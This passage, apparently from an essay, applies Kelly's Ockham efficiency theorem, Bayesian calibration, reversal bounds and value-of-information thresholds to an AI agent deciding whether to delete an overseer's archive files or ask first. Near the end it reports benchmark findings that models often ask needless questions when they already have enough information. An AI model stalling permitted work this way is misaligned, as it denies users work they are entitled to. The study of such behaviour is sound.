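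The count also penalises some retractions that an overseer would welcome. Suppose the agent has settled on "delete them all", and just before the final deletion the overseer mentions that the company has hired a new litigation lawyer. Most overseers would prefer the agent to withdraw its answer at that point. The withdrawal would count as a full retraction, and it would also violate stalwartness because the remark doesn't refute the hypothesis. *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability*, a later paper in the same tradition, uses a measure that fits this case better. It counts a reversal only when a method replaces one conclusion with another that contradicts it, so withdrawing an answer without giving a new one is not in itself a reversal.

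The most serious omission is that the theorem counts retractions but ignores the consequences of actions. Suppose the agent learns about the payroll files a minute after the final deletion. It can withdraw its conjecture, but that doesn't restore the files. The theorem still counts one retraction, the same as if the agent had learned about them after deleting the first small batch.

Adding lost files to the list of losses in Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's theory wouldn't be enough to fix this, because of how the theory ranks outcomes. They assume that the scientist cares more about eventually finding the truth than about avoiding any number of retractions and errors. They call such preferences *lexicographic*, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second, and point out that utilities can't represent them. The theory therefore has no exchange rate between a retraction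 and a lost file, or between either of these and finding the truth. The archive's overseer does have exchange rates, since a wrong deletion is twenty times as bad as a question. This overseer also wouldn't put eventual truth first, because learning the right policy after the final deletion is worth very little.

### Giving no answer

Even an overseer who cared only about retractions would have no reason to demand an answer now. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson include an *uninformative answer* in every question. In the archive, this answer is "the overseer wants some set of files kept, possibly none", which is certain to be true. It counts as Ockham at every stage, and a stalwart Ockham method converges as long as it doesn't give the uninformative answer forever. Kelly and Genin, in *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, state the razor as "Presume no more complexity than necessary", which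 limits what an agent may presume without requiring it to presume anything. *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* proves that when several simplest hypotheses conflict, a method must wait for information to decide between them in order to minimize reversals.

Two agents can both follow the razor but start answering at different times. The prompt agent answers "delete them all" before the first batch. The patient agent gives no answer until it has seen fifty batches, then gives the same answers as the prompt agent. The theorem ranks them equally, but in any particular world the patient agent retracts no more often than the prompt one, and sometimes less often. For example, if the legal exception comes up in batch 30, only the prompt agent has to retract.

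With the archive's figures, the difference is large. The calculation assumes a 0.4 probability that there is one exception, no chance of more than one, and reviews that continue indefinitely. The prompt agent retracts if the exception exists, so its expected number of retractions is 0.4. The patient agent retracts only if the exception exists and fifty batches fail to reveal it, so its expected number is 0.4 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.002.

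The patient agent also makes no more errors than the prompt one in any world, since silence never counts as an error. If only retractions and errors mattered, the agent would do best to stay silent for as long as possible. Only the requirement to converge rules out permanent silence, and it sets no deadline. Kelly describes an inquirer as pulled toward an answer by the aim of eventually reaching the truth, rather than pushed there by accumulating evidence.

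Kelly and Mayo-Wilson acknowledge that wanting to avoid retractions might encourage dogmatism, and that wanting to avoid errors might encourage suspending belief forever. They accept that the two aims conflict in some cases, but not in the worst cases their theorem compares. An overseer with one archive will probably not meet the worst case, and then the two aims do conflict.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "fast". An efficient method converges with few retractions and makes the unavoidable ones early, but it can take arbitrarily long to reach the truth. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argues that anyone who wants the truth soon, rather than eventually, would do better to measure simplicity by the length of computer programs. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, is more sympathetic. In *Occam's Razor* (2016), Shalizi favours Kelly's idea that the razor is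 a guide to inquiry rather than a description of the universe. He finds the formal definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, but expects that further work can fix them.

An agent can be too slow. The overseer may be paying for storage, or may have to tell the auditors on Friday which files will survive. Those are good reasons to want an answer, but the theorem doesn't include storage bills or deadlines, so it can't show that the agent has waited too long.

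### Why efficiency doesn't support prediction

Suppose the agent has answered "delete them all", and the question is whether that answer justifies running the final deletion. Fitzpatrick argues that retraction efficiency gives no reason to expect such a conjecture to predict well. The objection adapts one the philosopher Wesley Salmon made against Karl Popper in 1981.

Popper held that science progresses by trying to refute theories, and he called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated". But corroboration is only a record of past success. Salmon pointed out that people stake lives on the predictions of scientific theories when they build bridges and prescribe medicines. If corroboration carries no information about the future, it can't explain why it is rational to rely on the best-tested theory rather than another that also fits all the evidence so far.

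Kelly says Salmon's 1967 complaint about the weakness of long-run convergence prompted him and Schulte to count retractions. The count constrains which conjecture a scientist may currently put forward, but Fitzpatrick objects that it provides no confidence in that conjecture's predictions.

Fitzpatrick gives the example of a passenger about to board an aircraft. Standard aerodynamics fits all the evidence, but so does a grue-like variant on which aircraft that pass every safety check will start crashing tomorrow. An efficient method prefers the standard theory because starting with the variant risks an extra retraction at some point in an unlimited inquiry. But the passenger is flying tomorrow and needs a theory that is right about that flight. Fitzpatrick argues that, for all efficiency shows, the passenger might do just as well by choosing at random among the theories that fit the evidence.

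The archive agent is in the same position after ten quiet batches. Efficiency favours "delete them all" over "all except payroll", but it would have done so after one batch, or with a prior of 0.06 instead of 0.6. Since efficiency favours the simpler rule however likely the exception is, it gives no reason to expect the deletion to go well.

The LessWrong discussion contains a sharper case, in which a device has emitted a particle every ten seconds for the last million seconds and the question is how many it will emit in total. Kelly's razor gives no grounds for predicting that another will arrive in ten seconds. A commenter asks how such a notion of simplicity helps a person or an AI that has to make decisions. The post's author answers that much depends on how one poses the question. If the possible answers are "the device always emits a particle every ten seconds" and "it only sometimes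 does", then "always" is simpler, because a device that only sometimes does so can match the regular pattern for a while, but one that always does can never produce an irregular pattern. The author still considers it a flaw that the razor doesn't answer the original question, though perhaps no worse a flaw than the Bayesian's unexplained prior.

Fitzpatrick allows one exception. If background assumptions narrow the possibilities so far that the evidence soon eliminates all but one theory, the remaining theory deserves confidence. Suppose the overseer says that exactly one of the three groups of files must stay, and later confirms that legal and payroll can go. The agent can then be confident in "all except press", but it has reached that answer by elimination, without relying on simplicity.

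### Replies to the objection

Kelly argues that a commitment to efficient convergence calls for real belief. As Fitzpatrick reports the argument, scientists who don't take their conjectures seriously either will never converge, because they never settle on a belief, or will spend extra time deciding whether to promote a conjecture to a belief. Half-hearted use of the razor is therefore less efficient. Kelly generalizes this into *logical reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if an efficient, convergent method selects it.

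This is a weak argument for relying on a conjecture now. The extra time is spent before forming a belief, and under the theorem that delay doesn't count against a method. Logical reliabilism also differs from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's better-known reliabilism in a way that matters for action. On Goldman's account, a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. An overseer who knew that the agent's reading of its instructions was reliable in that sense would know something about the risk of a wrong deletion. Reliability in Kelly's sense guarantees only that the agent will eventually read its instructions correctly.

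Fitzpatrick considers two further replies on Kelly's behalf. One is that we should settle for efficiency because nobody can do better. No finite body of evidence guarantees a general claim, attempts to justify weaker forms of inductive support have failed to answer the sceptic, and attempts to connect simplicity with truth beg the question. Fitzpatrick accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion, because prediction is too central to science for an account of scientific method to do without it. Salmon had made a similar objection to Popper's attempt to remove confirmation from science, saying that science would not survive if the attempt succeeded. Fitzpatrick compares the proposal to an answer to scepticism about the external world that gives us no grounds for believing that we have hands.

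The other reply reintroduces probability as a tool. Kelly accepts that a scientist may use degrees of belief if they help with efficient convergence. If a Bayesian agent has suitable priors and converges efficiently, its credences have a kind of justification and could supply the missing confidence. Fitzpatrick answers that this justification still concerns the long run. In the archive, an agent that starts with a credence of 0.6 in "no exception" and one that starts with 0.99 can both answer "delete them all" until an exception appears, and both then converge equally efficiently. But the first agent initially thinks an exception is forty times as likely as the second does. Both agents meet the efficiency standard, so the overseer can't use it to decide which of them to trust with the final deletion.

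Fitzpatrick's objection succeeds against the step from conjecture to action but leaves much of Kelly's theory intact. Fitzpatrick agrees that Kelly has shown that preferring simple theories is a rational strategy for reasons connected with truth. Kelly also distinguishes finding the true theory from predicting well, since even if we knew the true theory, a simpler false one might give better estimates from limited data.

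An agent may still have good reason to expect "delete them all" to work. Elliott Sober has suggested that when simplicity seems to support a theory, the support often comes from local background knowledge, and Fitzpatrick thinks this is worth exploring. The suggestion fits the archive case well, because the agent's confidence comes from what it knows about this overseer and about how often reviews reveal exceptions. That confidence would be just as justified without Ockham's razor.

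### Accepting a conjecture without relying on it

Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance suggests a more modest use for the theorem. The agent could accept "delete them all" as a working hypothesis for inquiry without treating it as settled when it acts. It could report the hypothesis to the overseer as its current best account, draft a deletion list on that basis, and choose the next batches from the folders most likely to prove it wrong. None of this requires the hypothesis to be probable, so Fitzpatrick's objection doesn't apply. Retraction efficiency is also a sensible standard here, since an overseer reading a series of working hypotheses wouldn't want them to change unnecessarily.

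Inquiry and action are harder to separate than this suggests. Fitzpatrick notes that scientists use their best theories to design and interpret experiments, and that scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are true or nearly so, often take this as a sign of confidence in those theories. An agent's working hypothesis can shape its inquiry in the same way. If the agent leaves the payroll folder out of the reviews because its current hypothesis implies that nothing there needs protecting, it is already relying on the hypothesis, even though it has deleted nothing. It has also undermined its guarantee of convergence, which depends on every real exception eventually coming up in a review.

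The agent can safely use a working hypothesis to decide what to test, as long as the tests could still expose a mistake. But no test follows the final deletion, so before running it, the agent needs to know how likely it is that an exception remains. It can accept a hypothesis for the sake of inquiry without knowing this probability.

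## Calibrated belief and how often it should reverse

The overseer needs a reason to trust the agent's estimate of the probability that an exception remains. The usual test is *calibration*, which means that about 80% of the claims a forecaster makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise for every other level of confidence.

### The archive after a run of quiet reviews

Bayes' rule gives the agent its figure. If there is an exception, the chance that *n* batches in a row all pass quietly is 0.9ⁿ, so after *n* quiet batches the agent's credence in "no exception" is

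0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ)

It may help to picture 1,000 overseers with archives like this one, 400 of whom have an exception in mind.

| Batches reviewed | Overseers who have not objected | Of these, overseers with a hidden exception | Credence in "no exception" after that many quiet batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 739 | 139 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 649 | 49 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 617 | 17 | 0.97 |

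The last column is also the share of the remaining overseers who really have no exception, so an agent that reports these credences is calibrated if the 0.6 and the 0.1 are right. Each quiet batch multiplies the odds of "no exception" by only 1.11, and credence first passes 0.95 at the twenty-fifth batch. If a batch reveals an exception, credence drops to zero at once.

"Delete them all" is the simplest hypothesis in every row, so an Ockham agent could give the same answer throughout. The credence also shows that the risk of a wrong deletion has fallen from 40% to under 3%.

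### Calibration, accuracy and coherence

Calibration alone is a low standard. Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated. The equivalent here is an agent that never reads a review and tells every overseer that the chance of no exception is 0.6. It is right about the group but doesn't help any individual overseer.

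The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, measures accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Allan Murphy later showed that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is higher when a forecaster is better at telling cases apart. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency. In the archive this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every forecaster.

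The table compares three agents after ten batches. All three have access to the same reviews, and the second and third drop to zero if an exception appears.

| Agent | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Follows Bayes' rule, so says 0.81 if all is quiet | 0 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| Says 0.99 if all is quiet | 0.024 | 0.127 | 0.137 |

The overconfident agent is more accurate than the calibrated one that ignores the reviews. It could still do more damage, because an overseer who trusts its 0.99 confidence would expect one wrong deletion in a hundred but get nearly one in five.

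*Coherence* is a different property. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, so the believer would never consider a set of bets fair if it was certain to lose money. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but Kadane doesn't expect the person to still hold them after many days of actual weather.

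### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Coherence and calibration are nevertheless connected. In Dawid's setting, a forecaster uses everything they have seen so far to state a probability each day for something they will learn the next day, such as whether it rained. A critic then picks a set of days to check. The critic may use any information the forecaster had at the time, for example by choosing days when the forecast was close to 30% or days that followed rain. The choice can't depend on the outcome, because a critic who picked only dry days could make any forecaster look bad.

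Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster must assign probability 1 to passing every such check. Passing means that, if the checked days go on forever, the gap between the average forecast on those days and the proportion of those days on which the event happened shrinks to zero.

In the proof, the forecaster's error each day is the outcome minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knows, the expected error is zero. Dawid divides the error on the first checked day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, and adds up the results. Because each expected error is zero, the running total is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Its variance stays bounded because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, and a martingale with bounded variance converges. By a standard lemma about series, the average error then goes to zero.

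This standard is demanding because the critic can choose which days to check. A forecaster who treats each day's weather as independent of the last, and estimates only the overall frequency of rain, will look calibrated over the whole record. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, a critic who checks only the days after rain will find the forecasts too low. An agent that treats an overseer's objections as independent could fail in the same way if the overseer tends to object several times in one sitting and then not for weeks.

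All this concerns the forecaster's opinion of their own record. Dawid thinks it counts against the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster has to dismiss evidence of miscalibration, however strong it is. Suppose that events to which a forecaster gave 30% have happened only 20% of the time. The forecaster already knew about that record when they gave the next event 30%, so switching to 20% would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same information.

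Dawid does not accept this, because miscalibration is common and a sensible person shouldn't give probability zero to something that could easily happen. Dawid advises treating one's own probabilities like the output of a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and modify or discard once its predictions clash with the facts. Such a revision is incoherent, and Dawid admits that nothing guarantees it will improve matters. Kadane replies that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one. Kadane adds that a forecaster with a full prior has already decided how to respond to every possible discovery, which no human could do.

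Dawid's advice is easier to follow for an AI agent, because the agent was built and its overseer had no reason to consider it infallible. If the claims it makes with 95% confidence keep turning out to be false, the overseer can discount them without worrying whether the agent's beliefs remain coherent.

### Forecasters and adversaries

Dawid left open whether some prior could stay calibrated on every possible sequence of events by tracking its own record. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can. Suppose the real chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the real chance is 50 percentage points higher. If the forecast is above 50%, the real chance is 100% minus the forecast. Rain then falls on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%, so no forecast matches the long-run frequency of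 rain. As in Kelly's forcing argument, the method fails because events respond to it.

Nature can only do this if it can predict the forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated against any opponent, even one who knows the method and all past forecasts but not the next random draw. In a simple version of the rule, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40% and 50%, where rain has been too frequent after the lower one and too rare after the higher one. The forecaster then picks between them at random, with odds chosen so that neither discrepancy can grow much, whatever the weather.

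This rule uses only the forecaster's own record and no knowledge of weather. An agent could apply it to overseers and achieve an excellent calibration record without understanding what they want. A good record is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the forecasts also have high resolution.

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) uses related results to accuse Bayesians of pride ("orgulity"). Bayesian convergence theorems require an agent to be certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth. Yet Belot observes that for any Bayesian agent, there is a rich infinite family of data sequences that would prevent this convergence. For agents that are open-minded in a certain sense, such sequences are topologically typical, which means that the sequences on which the agent succeeds form a small set, roughly as fractions do among the real numbers. Belot's companion paper, *Failure of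 Calibration Is Typical*, reaches the same conclusion about calibration.

It is disputed whether this is a fair standard of modesty. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) argues that Belot's topological conditions defeat their own purpose, because they require extreme prior credences about matters such as the long-run behaviour of observed frequencies. For instance, in a topologically typical endless series of coin tosses, the proportion of heads never settles down, and it would be odd to call someone modest for being nearly certain of that in advance. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence is typical for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it isn't. Humbler alternatives have difficulties too, since Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) show in *Deceptive Credences* that two proposed kinds of "modest" credence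 can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

The archive is much simpler than this. It has a short list of hypotheses, and every real exception has a fixed chance of being discovered, so an agent with the right figures will converge with probability 1. A more ordinary worry is that the agent's figures are wrong.

### One overseer and one final deletion

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, but this overseer has only one archive. *The calibration question* (1984) objects that a long-run frequency is irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. It proposes treating calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and by its definition every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. This makes calibration meaningful for a single case, but Kadane's believer in odd-numbered rain would also count as well calibrated, so the overseer can't use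 the definition to decide whether to trust the agent.

The agent could build a track record with this overseer by forecasting each batch. It gives the first batch a 0.96 chance of passing quietly, and after thirty quiet batches it gives the next one a 0.997 chance. If the batches keep passing, these forecasts will look very good. But they would look just as good if the overseer had an exception in mind and reviews were much worse at revealing it than the agent assumes. Overestimating how well reviews reveal an exception is the mistake that matters most before the final deletion.

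A developer who has logs from many overseers can check the final claims directly by collecting the cases in which the agent reported 95% confidence and counting how many deletions were wrong. This takes many cases, because if the agent's 95% claims are right only 85% of the time, a check of twenty cases will still find at most one mistake about 18% of the time.

A good overall record can also hide large differences between overseers. Suppose the agent gives "no exception" a probability of 0.8 for every overseer. A quarter of its overseers are law firms, and "no exception" is true of half the law firms and 90% of the rest. The agent is then perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident about law firms. Dawid's theorem lets the critic choose which cases to check, so the critic could catch this, but only by thinking to check law firms separately.

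Mistakes may also come in clusters. Dawid discusses earlier work on people who estimate unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. If 80% of the true values turn out higher than a person's midpoint estimates, chance is not a plausible explanation. The errors are probably related because the same person made all the estimates. Similarly, one AI model may serve thousands of overseers, and if it overestimates how often people object to a bad deletion, it will be overconfident with all of them.

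Feedback affects whether the agent should expect to be calibrated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) find that someone who learns the outcome of every earlier event before making the next assessment always expects to be calibrated, while someone without that feedback expects it only under further conditions. The agent gets feedback on small batches within about a day. After a final deletion, a year may pass before anyone looks for a missing payroll file, and the agent may never hear about it.

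With a single overseer, a credence of 0.97 is best understood as a judgement about this case, supported by a record from similar cases. The more similar those cases are, the more the record supports the judgement.

### Where the prior comes from

The agent's credence of 0.97 after thirty batches depends partly on its prior of 0.6. That prior might come from records showing that about 40% of similar overseers had an exception. Without records, Bayesians commonly give simpler hypotheses higher priors.

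Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general version of this in 1964. Each hypothesis is a computer program that generates data, and its weight halves with every extra bit of length. If "delete everything" takes ten bits to write and "delete everything except legal" takes thirteen, the first starts out eight times as probable. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this prior as a combination of Ockham's razor, which favors simpler explanations, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, so they treat it as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

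Kelly's charge of circularity applies to this prior too. Kelly adds that program length depends on both the programming language and how the instruments record the data. An endless run of green emeralds produces a constant string if the instruments record "green" and "blue", but the string changes partway through if they record "grue" and "bleen".

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) restates the argument for Solomonoff's prior in Bayesian terms and agrees that the argument doesn't justify Occam's razor. In its analysis, the apparent preference for simplicity is actually an assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that a computer could in principle generate the patterns in the data.

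A subtler Bayesian argument seems to avoid the circularity. The simple theory and the complex theory both start with a prior of one half. The simple theory can be true in only one way, but the complex theory can be true in several, so its half is divided among them. In the archive, "some exception" covers seven combinations of legal, payroll and press, so each gets one fourteenth. If the evidence fits only "no exception" and "payroll alone", and fits them equally well, "no exception" ends up seven times as probable as "payroll alone".

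Kelly replies that the factor of seven was already in the prior, since assigning equal probability to all eight possibilities would have left the two survivors equally probable. Kelly's *Simplicity, Truth, and Probability* argues more generally that none of the standard statistical explanations shows, without circularity, how relying on simplicity could help us find true theories.

Bayesians can justify Ockham's razor using likelihoods. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* argues that under some circumstances the razor follows from deeper principles, and illustrates this with falling bodies. A law of motion with an extra adjustable term can fit the observations at least as well as a law without one. But for most values of that term, the law would have predicted something else, so on average it gave the actual observations a lower probability. Flexible theories in general lose likelihood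 this way, because they also assign probability to observations that didn't occur.

Kelly has a reply to this as well, since the size of the penalty depends on how the theory spreads its prior over the values of the extra term. The reply has less force in the archive, where the penalty comes from how overseers behave and not from an adjustable term. A hidden exception makes silence less likely because people tend to object when they see that a file they need is about to be removed. If we keep the 0.1 chance that a batch reveals an exception when there is one, ten quiet batches are nearly three times as likely if there is no exception. An agent that started with a credence of only 0.125 in "no exception" would reach 0.77 after thirty quiet batches and 0.97 after fifty. The prior affects how many reviews the agent needs, but a run of silence favours "no exception" from any starting point between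 zero and one.

The circularity charge is therefore a bigger problem for Bayesian explanations of Ockham's razor than for the agent, which only needs a probability it can defend to the overseer. The agent can defend that probability better by citing records than by arguing that the instruction is short.

Statistical learning theory offers a case for simplicity that needs no prior over hypotheses, although it too depends on earlier assumptions. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) treats simplicity as a property of the whole class of rules that a learner considers. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that delete every file older than some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1, because these rules can keep or delete any single file but can't keep the older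 of two files and delete the newer. The class of all conceivable deletion rules has an infinite VC dimension.

When the dimension is finite, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on a large enough random sample will probably do almost as well as the best rule in the class. Simpler classes have better guarantees. But the best cutoff rule may still be terrible if the overseer cares about lawsuits, so Sterkenburg concludes that prior knowledge limits how strongly the argument supports simplicity.

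### How often a Bayesian should reverse

A calibrated agent has to abandon some of the claims it was confident about. If it holds many claims at 0.95 and eventually learns whether each one is true, it should give up about 5% of them. An agent that never gives up any is either underconfident or ignoring evidence. One can also derive an upper bound on the number of reversals a Bayesian agent should expect.

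The derivation uses the fact that credence is a martingale under the agent's own prior. Before the first batch, the agent's credence in "no exception" is 0.6. It expects a quiet batch with probability 0.96, which would raise its credence to 0.625, and an objection with probability 0.04, which would lower it to 0. Its expected credence after the batch is therefore 0.96 × 0.625 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before. The two must be equal because an agent that expected to become more confident would already have reason to be more confident.

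Now suppose that the agent holds a claim at 0.95, and let *r* be the probability that its credence ever falls to 0.5 or below. Whenever that happens, the agent thinks at that moment that the claim is at least as likely to be false as true. So by its own reckoning, the claim falls to 0.5 and is also false with probability at least *r*/2. But the total probability that the claim is false is only 0.05. Therefore *r*/2 ≤ 0.05, and

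r ≤ 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

If an agent holds a claim with credence *p*, the probability that its credence ever falls to a lower level *c* is at most (1 − p)/(1 − c). The probability of a fall to 0.5 is at most 0.4 if the credence starts at 0.8, and at most 0.02 if it starts at 0.99.

If the truth always comes out, a claim held at 0.95 therefore has between a 5% and a 10% chance of falling to 0.5 or below at some point. In the archive the chance is 5%, as long as the reviews continue indefinitely, because an objection takes the agent's credence straight to zero and nothing else lowers it. Gradual evidence can raise the chance to 10%. For example, a series of ambiguous remarks by the overseer about auditors might gradually lower the agent's credence to exactly 0.5. Half of the claims that fall to 0.5 in this way are true, and the agent's credence in them will recover.

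Repeated swings should be very rare. From 0.5, the chance of climbing back to 0.95 is at most 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and the chance of a second fall is again at most 0.1. The probability that a claim held at 0.95 will fall to 0.5, recover fully and then fall again is the product of the three limits, at most about 0.005. If an agent frequently goes back and forth like this on what an overseer wants, its credences were too extreme.

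*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) gives a result that covers small changes of mind as well. It defines the *movement* of a belief as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the first batch, expected movement is 0.96 × 0.025² + 0.04 × 0.6² = 0.015, and expected uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.225, also by 0.015. Over the whole inquiry, expected movement can't exceed the initial uncertainty, which is 0.24 for a prior of 0.6 and 0.0475 for a prior of 0.95.

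Overseers could use this as a check, since it needs only a log of the agent's credences and no knowledge of how the agent reached them. A credence that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and back, twice, has a movement of 0.36 with no reduction in uncertainty. One such sequence could be bad luck, but if movement exceeds uncertainty reduction on average over many tasks, the agent is probably overreacting to each new message.

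### Reversals when the prior is wrong

We can also use expected reversals to work out when a Bayesian would follow Ockham's razor. Kelly compares the Ockham method with a rival that, like the guesser in the archive, starts with the complex answer. The rival drops that answer if no effect has appeared by a certain stage and returns to it if one appears later. With the archive's figures and a switch after ten batches with no effect, the expected number of retractions is 0.88 for the rival and 0.4 for the Ockham method.

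If 70% of overseers have an exception, as might be true at law firms, the ranking can change. The expected number of retractions is then 0.7 for the Ockham method but only 0.47 for a rival that waits for twenty quiet batches before switching. Kelly shows that the Ockham method has a lower expected number than every such rival only if the simple answer has a prior of at least one half. Kelly concludes that Bayesians must "either beg the question or rule strongly against Ockham." But neither outcome is a problem for an agent that took its prior from records. It will start with the simple answer where exceptions are rare and with the complex one where they are common.

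All of these expected numbers depend on the agent's figures being right. Suppose that 40% of overseers have an exception, but each batch has only a 0.01 chance of revealing it because people skim the lists. After thirty quiet batches, the agent reports 0.97 and puts the chance of ever falling to 0.5 at no more than 0.055. But a third of such overseers still have the exception, and if the reviews went on long enough, the agent would have to reverse for every overseer in that third.

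Kelly's worst-case bound holds despite this mistake. In a world with one exception, a stalwart Ockham agent retracts at most once, whatever its prior and however carelessly people read the lists. But the bound is the same whether one archive in three has a hidden exception or one in thirty, so the overseer can't use it to tell that the 0.97 is wrong.

An agent can protect itself partly by also being uncertain about how likely the reviews are to reveal an exception. If it gives equal credence to a 0.1 and a 0.01 chance per batch, it reports 0.79 after thirty quiet batches instead of 0.97. It can't learn which figure is right from further silence, since it would also see silence if there were no exception. It would learn more by slipping a few files that the overseer is known to need into a review batch and seeing whether the overseer objects.

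## The costs of acting, hedging and asking

After thirty quiet batches the agent's credence in "no exception" is 0.97. To decide whether to run the final deletion, it also needs to know what a mistake would cost and what a question would cost. If *p* is its credence, deleting everything unasked has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 20, since there is a 1 − p chance that the overseer wanted something kept. Asking costs 1 and, for now, always settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask whenever

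(1 − p) × 20 > 1

which means whenever *p* is below 0.95. Its credence is 0.9495 after 24 quiet batches and 0.954 after 25, so it should not delete everything unasked until it has seen 25.

Now suppose a wrong deletion costs only 2, perhaps because the overseer has a backup and would lose only an afternoon restoring it. Then asking is worthwhile only if *p* is below 0.5. The agent starts with *p* at 0.6, so it can delete everything immediately.

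| Quiet batches | Credence in "no exception" | Expected loss from deleting, if a mistake costs 20 | Expected loss from deleting, if a mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Asking a question adds a loss of 1, so the agent should ask wherever the expected loss of acting is higher than 1. The Ockham agent's conjecture is "delete them all" in every row. If there is a backup, the agent can act on that conjecture before the first review, but without one it should ask until the twenty-fifth.

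The threshold that Horvitz derived covers the general case. Let *a* be how much worse acting is than not acting if the user doesn't have the goal in question, and *b* how much better it is if the user does. The system should act when its probability that the user has the goal exceeds

p* = a / (a + b)

In the archive example, the alternative to deleting is asking. If there is an exception, deleting has a loss of 20 and asking has a loss of 1, so *a* is 19. If there is no exception, deleting has no loss and asking has a loss of 1, so *b* is 1. The threshold is therefore 19/20. With a backup, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

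The right confidence threshold depends on the stakes, so no single level suits every task. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared thresholds tuned by hand for each task with a method that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort. They tested both approaches on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points in high-cost settings.

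### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. M R and colleagues write it as the expected value of the assistant's best action once it has the answer, minus the expected value of its best action now. At the start of the archive task, deleting everything loses 8 on average and deleting with full knowledge loses nothing, so the answer is worth 8, while asking loses 1. After 25 quiet batches, the answer is worth 0.91 and asking still loses 1.

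An answer is no use to an agent if it wouldn't change what the agent does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give the example of a group choosing an apartment when the agent is missing one of their preferences. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the agent has no reason to ask. The archive agent may not know whether the overseer wants the files gone to save money or to tidy up, but if the same files go in both cases, it can remain uncertain about the reason.

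Current models find it hard to recognise when they already have enough information to act. Li, Lin and colleagues built 4,320 tasks in matched pairs, where only one task in each pair required a question or a change to the constraints. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 failures came on tasks where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551. The wording of the task explains part of this. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.3% when the instructions specified what a complete response had to contain.

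*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests an agent that has to plan an operation when a human operator knows facts that the records don't show. For each missing fact, a solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learns it. The test also includes control facts that don't change the best plan, so it can distinguish an agent that asks about what matters from one that simply asks a lot.

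Asking the overseer doesn't always remove all the risk. Suppose that an overseer who has an exception in mind remembers to mention it only half the time when the agent asks. Asking then removes only half the risk, so it is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × 20 × 0.5 exceeds 1, and the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.95 to 0.9. An agent with a less reliable overseer would therefore delete sooner, after 18 quiet batches instead of 25, even though the deletion is no safer. This is a reason to look for a better way to reduce the risk, such as a more specific question or a hedge.

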